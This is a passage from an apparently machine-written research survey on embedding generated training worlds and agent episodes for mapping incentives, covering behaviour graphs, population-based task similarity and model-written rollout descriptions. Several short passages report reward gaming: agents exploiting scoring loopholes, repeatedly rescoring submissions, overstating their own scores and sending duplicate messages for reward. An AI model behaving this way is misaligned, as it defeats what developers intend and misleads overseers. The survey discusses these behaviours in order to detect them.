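| Raw states | 75.0 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| Raw observations, by the SEABO method | 74.3 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Windows, variational autoencoder | 75.9 | 100.3 | 103.3 |
| Windows, diffusion encoder (TGE) | 81.1 | 98.9 | 106.8 |

Learned embeddings of windows clearly beat raw distances when the data contain some expert episodes. The advantage of denoising over reconstruction is smaller, and the autoencoder is slightly ahead in one column. Performance fell substantially with single-step windows, and lengthening the windows stopped helping well before they became very long.

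Cutting the expert's behaviour into separate, unordered 32-step clips made little difference: the score on Hopper was 67.8 instead of 67.9. This is convenient for imitation, but it means the method works without any record of how events more than 32 steps apart relate. Someone who wants one vector for a whole episode still has to combine the clips.

TGE also did poorly on one door-opening task, scoring 11.2 against 100.9 for a rival method, DILO. Qu and colleagues suggest that the embedding may reflect the phase of a task more than its success. A failed attempt to grasp a handle can look more like another failed grasp than like an expert already pulling the door. A map with the same weakness would group windows by "reaching" and "pulling", whether or not the agents earned any reward.

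Qu and colleagues set all actions to zero before computing an embedding, because the expert data contain no actions. This is another limitation for comparing dynamics, since the same walk in BASE and CARRIED would have the same vector whichever buttons the agent pressed.

### Behavior Graphs

One way to keep the order of events is to stop short of a single vector. Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, turn many robot episodes into a diagram of behaviours and the transitions between them:

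1. They embed every time step, by default with the part of the robot's own policy that processes observations.
2. They average the vectors over short sliding windows to reduce noise.
3. They compress the window vectors and sort them into K clusters, each of which counts as a behaviour.
4. They merge consecutive windows from the same cluster, so an episode becomes a sequence such as "reach, grasp, lift".
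5. They draw an arrow from each behaviour to its successors, and from the last behaviour to success or failure. The weight of an arrow from u to v is the fraction of departures from u that lead to v.

Suppose half the agents in a world pick up a key, open a door and succeed, while the other half try the door first, then pick up the key and run out of time. An average over behaviours is the same for both groups, but the graph contains arrows in both directions between the key and the door.

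The graph can still assign a probability to a path that no agent took. Half the departures from "key" lead to the door and half to failure, so multiplying the weights gives the path "start, key, failure" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This calculation assumes that the next behaviour depends only on the current one. Bauer and colleagues offer an alternative, prefix trees, where each point represents the whole sequence so far. A tree would show the two real paths, each with a probability of 0.5, but it grows with every new ordering.

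In a study, 18 participants examined 60 episodes of each of three robot tasks and chose what training data to collect next. The graphs reduced reported effort by 38% compared with videos, and the choices were about as good. Sixteen of the participants chose the graph when given the option.

Bauer and colleagues also used the graphs to estimate how far each episode had progressed, across 43 datasets. The estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the true order of time, against 0.769 for a small network trained on the same embeddings. This advantage did not extend to telling success from failure, where the graphs scored 0.802 and the small network 0.804, with 0.5 being chance. Robometer, a vision-language model, scored 0.824 on the same test.

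The choice of embedding affects which behaviours the clustering finds. In a test of how well the clusters matched the steps of a task, the policy's own features scored 0.226 out of 1, joint positions 0.132 and DINOv3 image features 0.113. All three scores are low, partly because the test counted a match only when the segments overlapped by at least 75%.

To compare generated worlds, a developer could cluster windows from all of them together and use each world's arrow weights as its vector. With ten behaviours, two outcomes and a starting point, there are at most 120 weights: 10 from the start to the behaviours, 90 between different behaviours and 20 from behaviours to outcomes. Recording how often each outcome occurs adds two more numbers. The vector keeps some information about the order of behaviours and stays readable, but only if the encoder recognises the same behaviour in settings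 as different as a forest and an ice cave.

### Separating the world from the agent

All these methods start from trajectories, and a trajectory is a joint product of world and agent. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as

Pr(τ) = ρ(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The starting distribution ρ and the dynamics P belong to the world, and the policy π belongs to the agent. An encoder can lower its loss by recording information about either the world or the agent. In Kang and Narasimhan's Formula 1 data, the embeddings were supposed to identify drivers, but the track was easier to identify from them than the driver.

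An encoder can also make the opposite mistake and treat one task as two because two agents attempted it, which is worse for a map of worlds. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, found that contrastive encoders trained on recordings from several tasks tended to recognise the policy instead of the task when only a few policies had collected the data.

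The cheapest protection is to run the same agents in every world. Suppose that the vector for agent j in world i is

zᵢⱼ = wᵢ + hⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where w comes from the world, h from the agent's habits and c from their interaction. Subtracting two worlds' vectors for the same agent cancels h but leaves the interaction. An agent that always presses right would still miss the difference between BASE and CARRIED. The agents must also be able to act in every world, which is difficult if one world uses a keyboard and another uses text commands.

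Parker-Holder and colleagues solve the reverse problem, comparing agents. They list each agent's actions in one shared set of states, so the comparison doesn't depend on which states each agent visited. To compare worlds the same way, one could fix a set of state-action pairs and record the result in each world, which is possible in code worlds with corresponding states.

If the same agents can't run in every world, averaging over several agents per world helps. With K independently chosen agents, the variance that their habits add to the average is 1/K of what one agent's would add. But running ten agents in each of 10,000 worlds takes 100,000 episodes, and the average can hide a loophole that only one skilled agent finds.

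Another option is to give the decoder a label for the agent that produced each episode, so that the world's vector doesn't have to encode the agent. This requires agents that appear in several worlds. If each agent appears in only one, its label also identifies the world, and the decoder can work without the world's vector. Using a learned agent embedding as the label carries a similar risk, since the Formula 1 embeddings contained information about the track.

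Changing the prediction target deals with the problem more directly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, divide a recording X into what reflects the agent's behaviour, X_b = (s, a), and what reflects the task, X_t = (r, s′). The information that an embedding Z holds about the recording then splits in two:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b).

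The first part is what Z reveals about rewards and next states beyond what the states and actions reveal. The second is what Z reveals about the states and actions themselves. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of episodes from agents that press right in BASE and agents that press left in REVERSED. An embedding that records only the more frequent button identifies the world perfectly in this dataset, but the first part is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit, so the embedding will fail on episodes from a different agent.

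Qian and colleagues train a transformer to predict the next state's features from the history of observations and actions. Each observation includes the previous reward, so the model has to predict rewards too. A second loss pulls vectors from the same task together and separates those from different tasks. The researchers report better results than earlier methods, including on unfamiliar tasks and tasks with rare rewards.

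The second loss needs task labels. If a developer labels every generated world as a separate task, training will push BASE and REDRAWN apart even though the task is the same in both.

Jia and colleagues instead train an agent to act in learned models of the worlds and seek out behaviour that makes tasks hard for the encoder to tell apart. The encoder then trains on those episodes. This improved results in simulated locomotion, but it depends on accurate models of the dynamics and deals only with tasks that differ in their dynamics. For tasks that differ in their rewards, Jia and colleagues point to a simpler fix, calculating the reward each task would have given for the same recorded steps. That would separate BASE from COIN with a single walk, if the developer can run both reward functions.

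*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an encoder so that its embeddings reveal less about the habits of the agents that collected the data. A second network generates actions like those in the recordings, and the encoder is trained to make the generated actions as unpredictable as possible. In the experiments, the embeddings then captured the tasks more accurately.

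This can remove too much for a map of incentives. An agent trained in BASE presses right because the door gives a reward, and one trained in REVERSED presses left for the same reason. The worlds' rewards shaped these habits, and when the recordings contain no rewards, the habits may be the only evidence of what the rewards were.

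## Describing a world by how different agents respond to it

An agent's habits are a nuisance when a researcher wants an embedding of the world alone, but differences between agents can also be used to measure the world. If the same agents run in every world, each world can be described by which of them succeed there. Two worlds where the same agents succeed can then count as similar, even if they share no pictures, words or rules.

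*EnvSched* (2026), a method for scheduling agents' training tasks, gives an example of tasks that look different but require much the same work. To correct a patient's allergies in a health-record system, edit a mood diary, or move a claim towards approval, an agent must find a record, check that it is allowed to change it, and make a few specific edits.

In the corridor worlds, three agents with fixed habits are enough to show the idea. A 1 means that the agent earns the reward.

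| World | Always right | Always left | Right three times, then left | Results that differ from BASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| REDRAWN | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COIN | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| REVERSED | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CARRIED | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A map of incentives should have this arrangement. But without the third agent, BASE and COIN would have the same results. If the agents chose their actions from the picture, one that had practised only in forests might fail in the ice cave, which would separate REDRAWN from BASE.

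Visús, García and Fernández call such comparisons performance-based in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), as opposed to model-based ones, which compare states, transitions or rewards directly. They consider the best measure to be reuse gain, which is how much learning one task improves learning another. But reuse gain can be measured only after the training it is meant to guide. Testing every ordered pair of 1,000 worlds would take 999,000 training runs. Checking whether two environments' training updates conflict, as Zhu and colleagues did, takes less computation but still requires computing updates in each environment, whereas a fixed population of agents only has to attempt each world.

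### Mutual information between two tasks

Mahajan, Tzannetos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents*, count two tasks as similar if an agent's result on one helps to predict its result on the other. Let Oᵢ be 1 if an agent drawn at random from the population solves task i, and 0 if it fails. The similarity of tasks i and j is the mutual information

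I(Oᵢ; Oⱼ) = H(Oᵢ) − H(Oᵢ | Oⱼ),

where H is entropy in bits.

Suppose there are four equally likely agents, and only the first two solve task 1. The task's success pattern is 1100, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If task 2 has the same pattern, an agent's result on task 2 determines its result on task 1, so the tasks share 1 bit of information.

If task 2's pattern is 1010, one of the two agents that solve it also solves task 1, and so does one of the two that fail it. An agent's result on task 2 therefore doesn't help predict its result on task 1, and the tasks share 0 bits of information.

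Here each agent always gets the same result on the same task. Randomness in the results reduces the measure. If every agent solved a task at random half the time, even the results on that task and on an exact copy of it would share 0 bits of information.

### Learning an embedding from comparisons

Mahajan and colleagues use these similarities to train a network that turns a description of a task into a vector E. They need only the order of the similarities. If tasks 1 and 2 share more information than tasks 1 and 3, the loss is

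log(1 + exp(E₁·E₃ − E₁·E₂)),

which falls as the dot product of the more similar pair rises above the other. A second loss compares the lengths of two vectors and makes the harder task's vector longer, where the harder task is the one that fewer agents solve. Direction can then represent the skills a task requires, and length its difficulty.

Mahajan and colleagues built populations of about 25 to 135 agents by saving copies at different stages of training, starting with untrained ones. For variety, they disabled certain actions in some agents or trained them on a narrower range of tasks.

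In one test, an agent moves along a line, collects keys and unlocks a door. There are four keys, each type of door requires two of them, and the agent may start with some of the keys. The embedding formed a separate cluster for each set of keys the agent still had to collect.

The table gives silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from other clusters. The comparison method trains its embedding to predict rewards and next states.

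| Tasks | What varies | Random network | Prediction | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and doors | Rewards | 0.036 | −0.037 | 0.753 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Dynamics | 0.015 | 0.242 | 0.325 |
| Steering through a gate | Dynamics | 0.104 | −0.010 | 0.380 |
| Rearranging markers on a grid | Both | −0.058 | −0.002 | 0.811 |

Prediction did reasonably well only on the pole tasks, which differ at almost every step. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that it fails when tasks differ in only a few transitions. This is common in generated worlds, where a single coin can decide the reward. The researchers chose the correct clusters by intuition, so the scores partly measure agreement with their view of the tasks.

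The embeddings could also be used to predict whether an agent would succeed at a task. Given the agent's results on a quiz of up to 20 other tasks, a weighted vote of the nearest quiz tasks predicted its success almost as well as knowing its true chance of success. This also held for agents outside the original population. In another test, the embeddings picked the most similar of ten tasks about as well as direct estimates from half the population, and better than comparing expert trajectories.

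Once trained, the network embeds a new task without running any agents. But its input is the task's starting state, which includes facts such as the type of door. A video world has no file listing such facts, so a developer would have to train the network on images or text, or use the agents' results directly.

### Opposite skills

Mutual information does not distinguish agreement from opposition. With two agents that always press right and two that always press left, BASE has the success pattern 1100 and REVERSED has 0011. Every agent that succeeds on one task fails on the other, and vice versa. Because each result determines the other, the tasks share 1 bit, the same as if their patterns were identical.

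A signed correlation repairs this. If pᵢ is the share of agents that solve task i, and pᵢⱼ the share that solve both tasks, then

φ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).

| Success patterns | Mutual information | Correlation φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 and 1100 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1100 and 1010 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 1100 and 0011 | 1 bit | −1 |
| 1100 and 1111 | 0 bits | Undefined |

To turn this into a map, a researcher can subtract each pattern's own average from it and scale the result to length 1. The squared distance between two worlds is then 2 − 2φ, which is 0 for identical patterns and 4 for opposite ones. These steps remove the overall success rate, which therefore needs its own coordinate.

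The problem may be milder in a mixed population. In the pole-balancing test, Mahajan and colleagues found separate clusters for tasks in which the same action moves the cart in opposite directions. Their population included untrained agents, which tend to fail both kinds of task, and agents trained on both kinds. These two groups probably weakened the link between success on one kind and failure on the other.

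An earlier method keeps the direction by using ranks. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that invents obstacle courses for two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. Every current and archived agent tries each new course. The system clips very low and very high scores, treating outright failure and full competence as uninformative. It then replaces the scores with ranks from −0.5 to 0.5 and uses the list of ranks as the course's embedding.

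A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course full of stumps. Two courses that rank the agents in exactly opposite orders are as far apart as possible.

Wang and colleagues found that these ranks produced courses as varied and difficult as those produced with a hand-designed description for that terrain, but used 82.4% more computation. The ranks also worked for more complex landscapes drawn by a neural network, for which there was no obvious way to write such a description.

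### A robot's first impression

Success or failure is a coarse response because it gives only one bit per attempt. A neural network's activations contain thousands of numbers, and a researcher can record them before the robot moves.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses robot policies' activations to find varied situations in which the policies fail. The policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that control a simulated scene, including object positions, lighting, colours and the camera's pose. It runs the policy four times in each scene and averages the activations from the last layer before the action output, taken at the start of each run. Zhao and colleagues call this average the policy's "first impression" of an environment.

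Q-DEG reduces the activations to two coordinates, which retain about half of the variance, and divides the plane into a 100 by 100 grid. The search is rewarded for scenes that cause many failures or fall in cells where it has found few failures. If all four attempts fail, the scene counts as having no failures, because further training also requires successful attempts.

The table shows success rates after that training, averaged over the standard tasks and three sets of difficult scenes.

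| Source of extra training | π₀-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.17% | 61.35% | 67.20% |
| Random changes near the standard scenes | 49.44% | 70.10% | 68.70% |
| Search for failures only | 45.52% | 64.83% | 79.14% |
| Q-DEG | 56.07% | 79.21% | 80.88% |

Q-DEG did best with all three policies, and its scenes were more varied than those from the other two searches, as measured by DINOv2 embeddings of the first image. This is good evidence that searching for variety helps. But none of the comparisons ran the same search with image embeddings, so the results don't show that activations define variety better than an image embedding would. They also don't show that activations separate tasks, because the search kept each task's instruction fixed while it changed the scene.

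A first impression can reflect anything the policy receives at the start, including the scene, the instruction and, in some policies, the position of the robot's arm. It can also reflect what the policy has learned to expect from similar scenes, but not what happens after the first action. BASE, CARRIED and COIN have the same opening frame, so without an instruction a policy would have the same activations in all three. An instruction such as "collect the coin" could distinguish COIN from the other two, but it would not reveal a loophole in the scoring because it describes the intended task.

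*SAFE* (2025), the source of Zhao and colleagues' choice of layer, tracks the activations throughout an attempt. Failing attempts at different tasks end up in the same region of activation space, called the "failure zone". In one example, the robot starts outside this zone and enters it only after dropping a pot. Activations from the whole episode would therefore be more informative about a world's dynamics than those from a single frame, but collecting them requires running the episode.

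### Agent Behavior Maps

The same kind of comparison can locate agents instead of worlds. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) start with a fixed set of recorded trajectories. For each recorded action, they compute the probability that a language-model agent would have chosen it after the same history, so the agent never has to act in the environment.

If ℓᵢₘ is the logarithm of agent i's probability for recorded action m, and ℓ̄ᵢ is the agent's average over all M actions, then the agent's coordinates are

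zᵢₘ = (ℓᵢₘ − ℓ̄ᵢ)/√M.

Subtracting an agent's average log-probability removes the effect of its overall confidence. An agent with log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 then has the same position as one with −2, −3 and −4, because both favour the same actions by the same margins.

Fujikawa and colleagues mapped 100 language models using 500 trajectories from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. They predicted each model's success rate in ALFWorld from the known rates of nearby models on the map. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. In MiniWoB++, a set of web tasks, the correlation was only 0.28 for predictions from nearby models, compared with 0.64 for predictions from size.

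Models close together on the map also acted alike. In ALFWorld, neighbours' action sequences were more similar than those of models with nearly equal success rates, so the coordinates capture more than skill. This similarity faded by about the 30th-nearest neighbour, which makes large distances hard to interpret.

The method can't be reversed to map worlds without running agents, because dividing one agent's probability for a trajectory by another's cancels the world's dynamics and leaves only the two policies. But it could help a developer choose a varied population of agents, since agents that lie close together on the map would mostly duplicate each other's results. The map can't include closed models that don't provide probabilities for a given text, or show how agents differ in situations that the recordings never reach.

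### Costs and blind spots

In the key-and-door test, Mahajan and colleagues sampled each of 100 agents 100 times to estimate similarities. The same procedure in 10,000 generated worlds would take 100 million episodes. Even one pass is expensive for agents built on large language models. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that evaluating one agent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so 100 agents would cost $35,000 to $50,000.

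Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues reduce the cost by predicting results. They give each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and estimate the chance of success as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

A linear model then predicts β for tasks that no agent has tried, using features of the problem, its solution and its tests. The score is how often a random success gets a higher estimate than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predictions scored 0.841, against 0.718 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. On SWE-bench Pro, the best version scored 0.696.

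These predictions can't replace a varied population, because the formula assumes that a more able agent has a better chance on every task. If one agent succeeds in BASE and fails in REVERSED, and another does the opposite, no values of θ and β can describe both. A map built from β alone would sort worlds only by difficulty, so it would place opposite tasks of equal difficulty at the same point.

Like occupancy, the map changes when the agents change. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that success probability measures difficulty relative to a particular agent and grader. If all four agents in the corridor learn to read the scene and walk to the reward, BASE and REVERSED both get the pattern 1111, and the map no longer separates them. A developer can prevent this by keeping old agents in the population, as Enhanced POET does, and adding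 new agents as extra coordinates.

Two worlds look identical if every agent solves both or every agent fails both. When Mahajan and colleagues disabled all the actions for picking up keys, the tasks that required keys merged into a single cluster, regardless of which keys they required. Stronger agents can make such worlds distinguishable. Zhao and colleagues drew 800 scenes at random from wide ranges and made four attempts in each. The average number of scenes with both successes and failures was 0 for π₀-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π₀.₅.

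A world with a scoring loophole produces the same pattern of responses as a sound one if every agent succeeds in the intended way. The loophole affects the map only if some agent exploits it, so a population meant to detect bad incentives should include agents trained hard to maximise reward.

Partial scores help with tasks that are too hard. In *EnvSched*'s allergy task, five of eight attempts never identified the patient and scored zero, while the other three earned different scores for the edits they completed. A pass-or-fail score could hide those differences. Mahajan and colleagues suggest extending their method in a similar way, using how far an agent's return falls short of the maximum. If no agent earns anything, though, the only ways to learn what the world rewards are to try a more capable agent or inspect the world's rules.

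## Text descriptions of rollouts

Success rates show which agents earn the reward in a world, but not what the agents did. One agent may fail a task because it never finds the key, while another fails the same task because it picks up the key but walks past the door. A language model can read or watch an episode and describe what happened. A text encoder, a network that gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors, then turns the description into an embedding.

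A description can be written to leave out scenery, and anyone can check it against the recording. But the embedding contains only what the model wrote, including its mistakes.

### From an episode to a named group

Descriptions are easier to compare if they follow a fixed schema, a list of fields that the model fills in for every episode. For a generated world, the fields could be the agent's goal, the obstacles, the agent's actions, the outcome and the events that earned a reward. Without a schema, two descriptions of the same episode might differ only because one mentions the weather.

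Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, used descriptions to sort 18,240 episodes of AI agents doing scientific work. The agents wrote code to solve problems such as estimating a galaxy's redshift from its image, and they could use specialist models that other scientists had published. The method has five steps:

1. A language model acting as judge reads the whole log of an episode, the task, its intended solution, the agent's final files and some automatically computed facts, such as the score. It describes the result, the root cause of any error, the use of specialist models, the agent's checks on its own work, its planning and the quality of its execution.
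2. A text encoder called Sentence-BERT embeds the descriptions, with each of the six fields kept separate.
3. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of descriptions within each field. It leaves isolated points unassigned, and the researchers add those to the most similar cluster.
4. The judge reads a sample from each cluster and writes a short, general label.
5. The judge reads all the labels for a field and merges near-duplicates, leaving at most eight categories.

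Each episode then has one category per field, and researchers can count how often each category occurs under different instructions. Asking agents more firmly to verify their answers raised the share that checked their work against reference data only from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters checked just the format. Adding a tool that scored the agent's current answer roughly tripled the share that checked against reference data.

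The third step can hide bad incentives. If only a few agents discover a loophole, their descriptions may be isolated points, which this step adds to the nearest large cluster. A separate rule flagged 4.4% of the episodes with the scoring tool as probable attempts to find the right answer by repeatedly editing and rescoring a submission. A category such as "checks against a reference" could include both those episodes and honest checks. A developer should therefore read the isolated descriptions before merging them.

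### Describing the design instead of the episode

A developer can also embed the prompt or code that defines a world. This requires no agents, but the text covers only what the designer asked for or what the rules allow, not what agents do there.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind. Language models generated tasks for a simulated robot and wrote the code for each world, including its reward function. An archive stored every task's description and code, and a text encoder embedded the two together. The system used the embeddings to find related tasks as inspiration for the next one, and to choose which trained agent should start on it. To measure variety, the researchers reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, divided the result into a grid and counted the cells containing a task. The system filled significantly more cells with the archive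 than without it.

Two of their examples show how a map of incentives based on a task's design can be misleading. For the task "run forward", success might mean passing a certain point, while the reward depends on speed and on joint movements that resemble running. An agent trains on the reward, so the words "run forward" leave out part of what it learns to do. In the other example, a robot must either kick a ball into a moving target or steer the ball around it. The two reward functions are opposed, but the rest of the code can be identical, so an embedding of the code may place the two tasks close together.

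Measuring variety with a grid has the drawback that the count depends on the size of the cells. The Vendi score avoids this by estimating the effective number of different items in a collection. For n items, a researcher fills a table with the cosine similarity of every pair and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this table add up to 1 and show how evenly the items spread over independent directions. The score is

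V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, so V = 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0, each eigenvalue is 1/n and V = n. For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so V is 1.75 when s = 0.5 and 1.22 when s = 0.9.

In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this score to study a language model that writes its own training worlds as Python programs and learns to solve them. To keep the worlds varied, they based them on documents from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts. The Vendi score divided by the number of worlds was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them, so 100 worlds were about as varied as 68 unrelated ones in the first case and four in the second. At one point, the model without documents wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The gap also appeared with a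 simpler text encoder based on word frequencies, which gave 0.53 and 0.05.

A more varied collection was not always better for training, as the model's average scores on eight benchmarks show.

| Version of SPADE | Vendi score per world | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | 50.2 |
| Full system | 0.68 | 58.3 |
| No memory of earlier worlds | 0.69 | 53.2 |
| No documents | 0.04 | 53.5 |
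| No memory, and no training in writing worlds | 0.70 | 40.5 |

The most varied worlds made the model worse than it had been before training. The version without documents improved despite its low Vendi score, although its benchmark result comes from its best checkpoint, which coincided with a brief peak in variety. The score helps detect when a generator has started to repeat itself, but it doesn't measure whether worlds are suitably difficult. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the full system's advantage to better control of difficulty.

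### Ability profiles and the choice of 30 environments

Zhu and colleagues compared using descriptions of designs with using descriptions of episodes to choose training environments. Their pool contains 200 visual environments, mostly puzzles, games and mazes. A language model divided recorded trajectories into abilities.

GPT-5 starts a new segment whenever the agent begins doing something with a different function. The researchers prompt it for labels general enough to apply to several environments but specific enough to separate them, such as "solve path planning". "Planning" would fit almost anything, and "read arrow at current cell" would fit only one game. GPT-5 then merges labels with the same meaning, and the researchers discard abilities with a frequency below 10%. The remaining abilities are either core, meaning essential to the task, or soft, such as formatting an answer.

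The researchers compare the environments' ability profiles by embedding the labels and weighting them by frequency. They multiply that weight by 0.3 for soft abilities and for transitions between abilities, so that two unrelated games don't count as similar merely because both require a neatly formatted answer.

Their method, Ability-aware Environment Selection (AES), builds a set S one environment at a time. At each step it adds the environment e with the highest

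gain(e | S) = new coverage − redundancy − conflict.

New coverage is the total weight of the abilities in e that S doesn't yet include. Redundancy is the highest similarity between e's profile and that of any environment in S. The last term is

conflict = max over e′ in S of max(0, −cos(gₑ, gₑ′)),

where g is an environment's gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the agent's weights. Two environments conflict if their gradients point in opposing directions. For example, an environment that adds abilities with a total weight of 2 might have a similarity of 0.6 to its closest match in S and a cosine of −0.3 with its most opposed member. Its gain is then 2 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1.

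AES stops once the set covers every core ability. The 30 environments it chose include a maze with a key and a locked door, a slippery frozen lake, a small sudoku, Texas hold'em and a puzzle about freeing a car from traffic. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different sets of environments, using the same number of training samples each time. The table shows its results in 30 other environments not used in any training run. The last column averages the relative changes in the two scores.

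| Training environments | Number | Single-turn success | Multi-turn return | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 | – |
| Full pool, minus the test environments | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 7.5% |
| Random, balanced across human-made categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 2.2% |
| Chosen by embedding task descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 2.8% |
| Chosen by embedding code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 19.5% |
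| AES | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 40.3% |
| AES without the redundancy term | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 25.3% |
| AES without the conflict term | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 2.8% |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, AES also beat the full pool, by 47.1% to 15.9%. The paper's headline gain of 143.2% includes the effect of a separate curriculum and was measured on the same types of environment as in training, so it is not a measure of AES.

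With a fixed number of samples, a larger pool means fewer samples per environment, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 5.7 times as much data for the full pool. Training on the full pool then gave a single-turn score of 20.5, almost the same as with AES, but the multi-turn score of 9.8 was still lower than with AES.

The last row of the table makes the result less encouraging for text embeddings. Without the conflict term, AES relies on the ability profiles alone. This version did no better overall than embedding the task descriptions, and did worse than embedding the code. The conflict term uses gradients, which come from training computations, not from text.

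Even accurate ability profiles would map incentives poorly. Walking right in BASE and walking left in REVERSED both count as path planning, even though the two worlds reward opposite behaviour.

### Errors in model-written descriptions

A model summarising a long episode has to leave things out, and readers may not notice. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. One language model shortened each game from about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 10,000, then summarised the summaries in batches. Another used the results to propose 14 hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour had changed during training.

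The summaries covered broad strategy, such as alliances against Germany, but largely missed smaller habits, such as the agent's growing tendency to speak like Napoleon. The researchers found these habits by running the full text through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses from summaries as more helpful than those from the autoencoder. The researchers also tested whether a hypothesis helped a language model distinguish early training excerpts from later ones. By their count, three of the 14 hypotheses from summaries helped, compared with 26 of 29 based on groups of autoencoder features. When people tried the same task, one of six hypotheses from summaries improved their accuracy, compared with seven of 12 from the autoencoder. The excerpts given to the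 language model were only 250 tokens long, which puts hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. Even so, the experts' high ratings did not reliably indicate whether a hypothesis would help anyone recognise the behaviour.

Automatically computed facts can be incomplete too. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, counting commands that named a specialist model's folder suggested that agents had run the model in 66% of episodes. Counting scripts that loaded the model raised the figure to 99.8%, so a judge relying on the first count would have misdescribed about a third of the episodes.

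Video adds perception errors. For example, Kim and colleagues' video-language model couldn't report differences in speed. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues found vision-language models too inaccurate to judge success, so they used generated code instead, and its judgments agreed with people's 72.7% of the time. Vision-language models have improved since then, and SIMA 2's developers rely on one to score videos.

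A model can also invent a goal for an agent that was wandering at random, because it will usually fill in a goal field if the schema has one. The agent's own account may be unreliable too, since Wiedmann and colleagues found that agents overestimated their scores on average. They instruct the judge to treat such reports as claims to check against the log. They also let it answer "no_identifiable_error", so that it doesn't have to make up a mistake. A schema for generated worlds should allow "unknown" as a goal for the same reason.

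The choice of fields limits what the embedding can separate. Wiedmann and colleagues ask for descriptions without details of the scientific domain, because they want to compare behaviour across tasks. Under that schema, successful walks in BASE and COIN would both be described as direct routes to a clean success. If one model writes the descriptions, assigns the labels and does the merging, the later steps may also repeat an early misreading instead of exposing it.

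The most harmful error for a map of incentives is to confuse what the agent did with what it was rewarded for. In the Diplomacy experiment, the agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during certain phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A model that described these games without the reward log could reasonably conclude that diary entries were rewarded. Reward information should therefore come from the log or the reward function, and never from the agent's behaviour.

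### REDRAWN and COIN in words

The corridor worlds show how much depends on the schema. The table describes one successful episode in each world. The agent presses left four times in REVERSED and right four times in the others.

| World | Setting | Buttons | Movement | Paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | Forest | Right | Cell 1 to the door | Reaching the door |
| REDRAWN | Ice cave | Right | Cell 1 to the door | Reaching the door |
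| COIN | Forest | Right | Cell 1 to the door | Reaching the coin |
| REVERSED | Forest | Left | The door to cell 1 | Reaching cell 1 |
| CARRIED | Forest | Right | Cell 1 to the door | Reaching the door |

If similarity is the share of matching fields, REDRAWN and COIN each match BASE in three of four fields. A map based on the whole description would therefore place them equally far from BASE, although REDRAWN has the same incentive as BASE and COIN does not. Removing the setting raises REDRAWN's similarity to 1 and lowers COIN's to two thirds, so REDRAWN is now closer to BASE, as it should be on a map of incentives.

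A text encoder isn't designed to weight every field equally, so "ice cave" may change the vector more than "coin" does. Embedding each field separately lets the researcher choose the weights.

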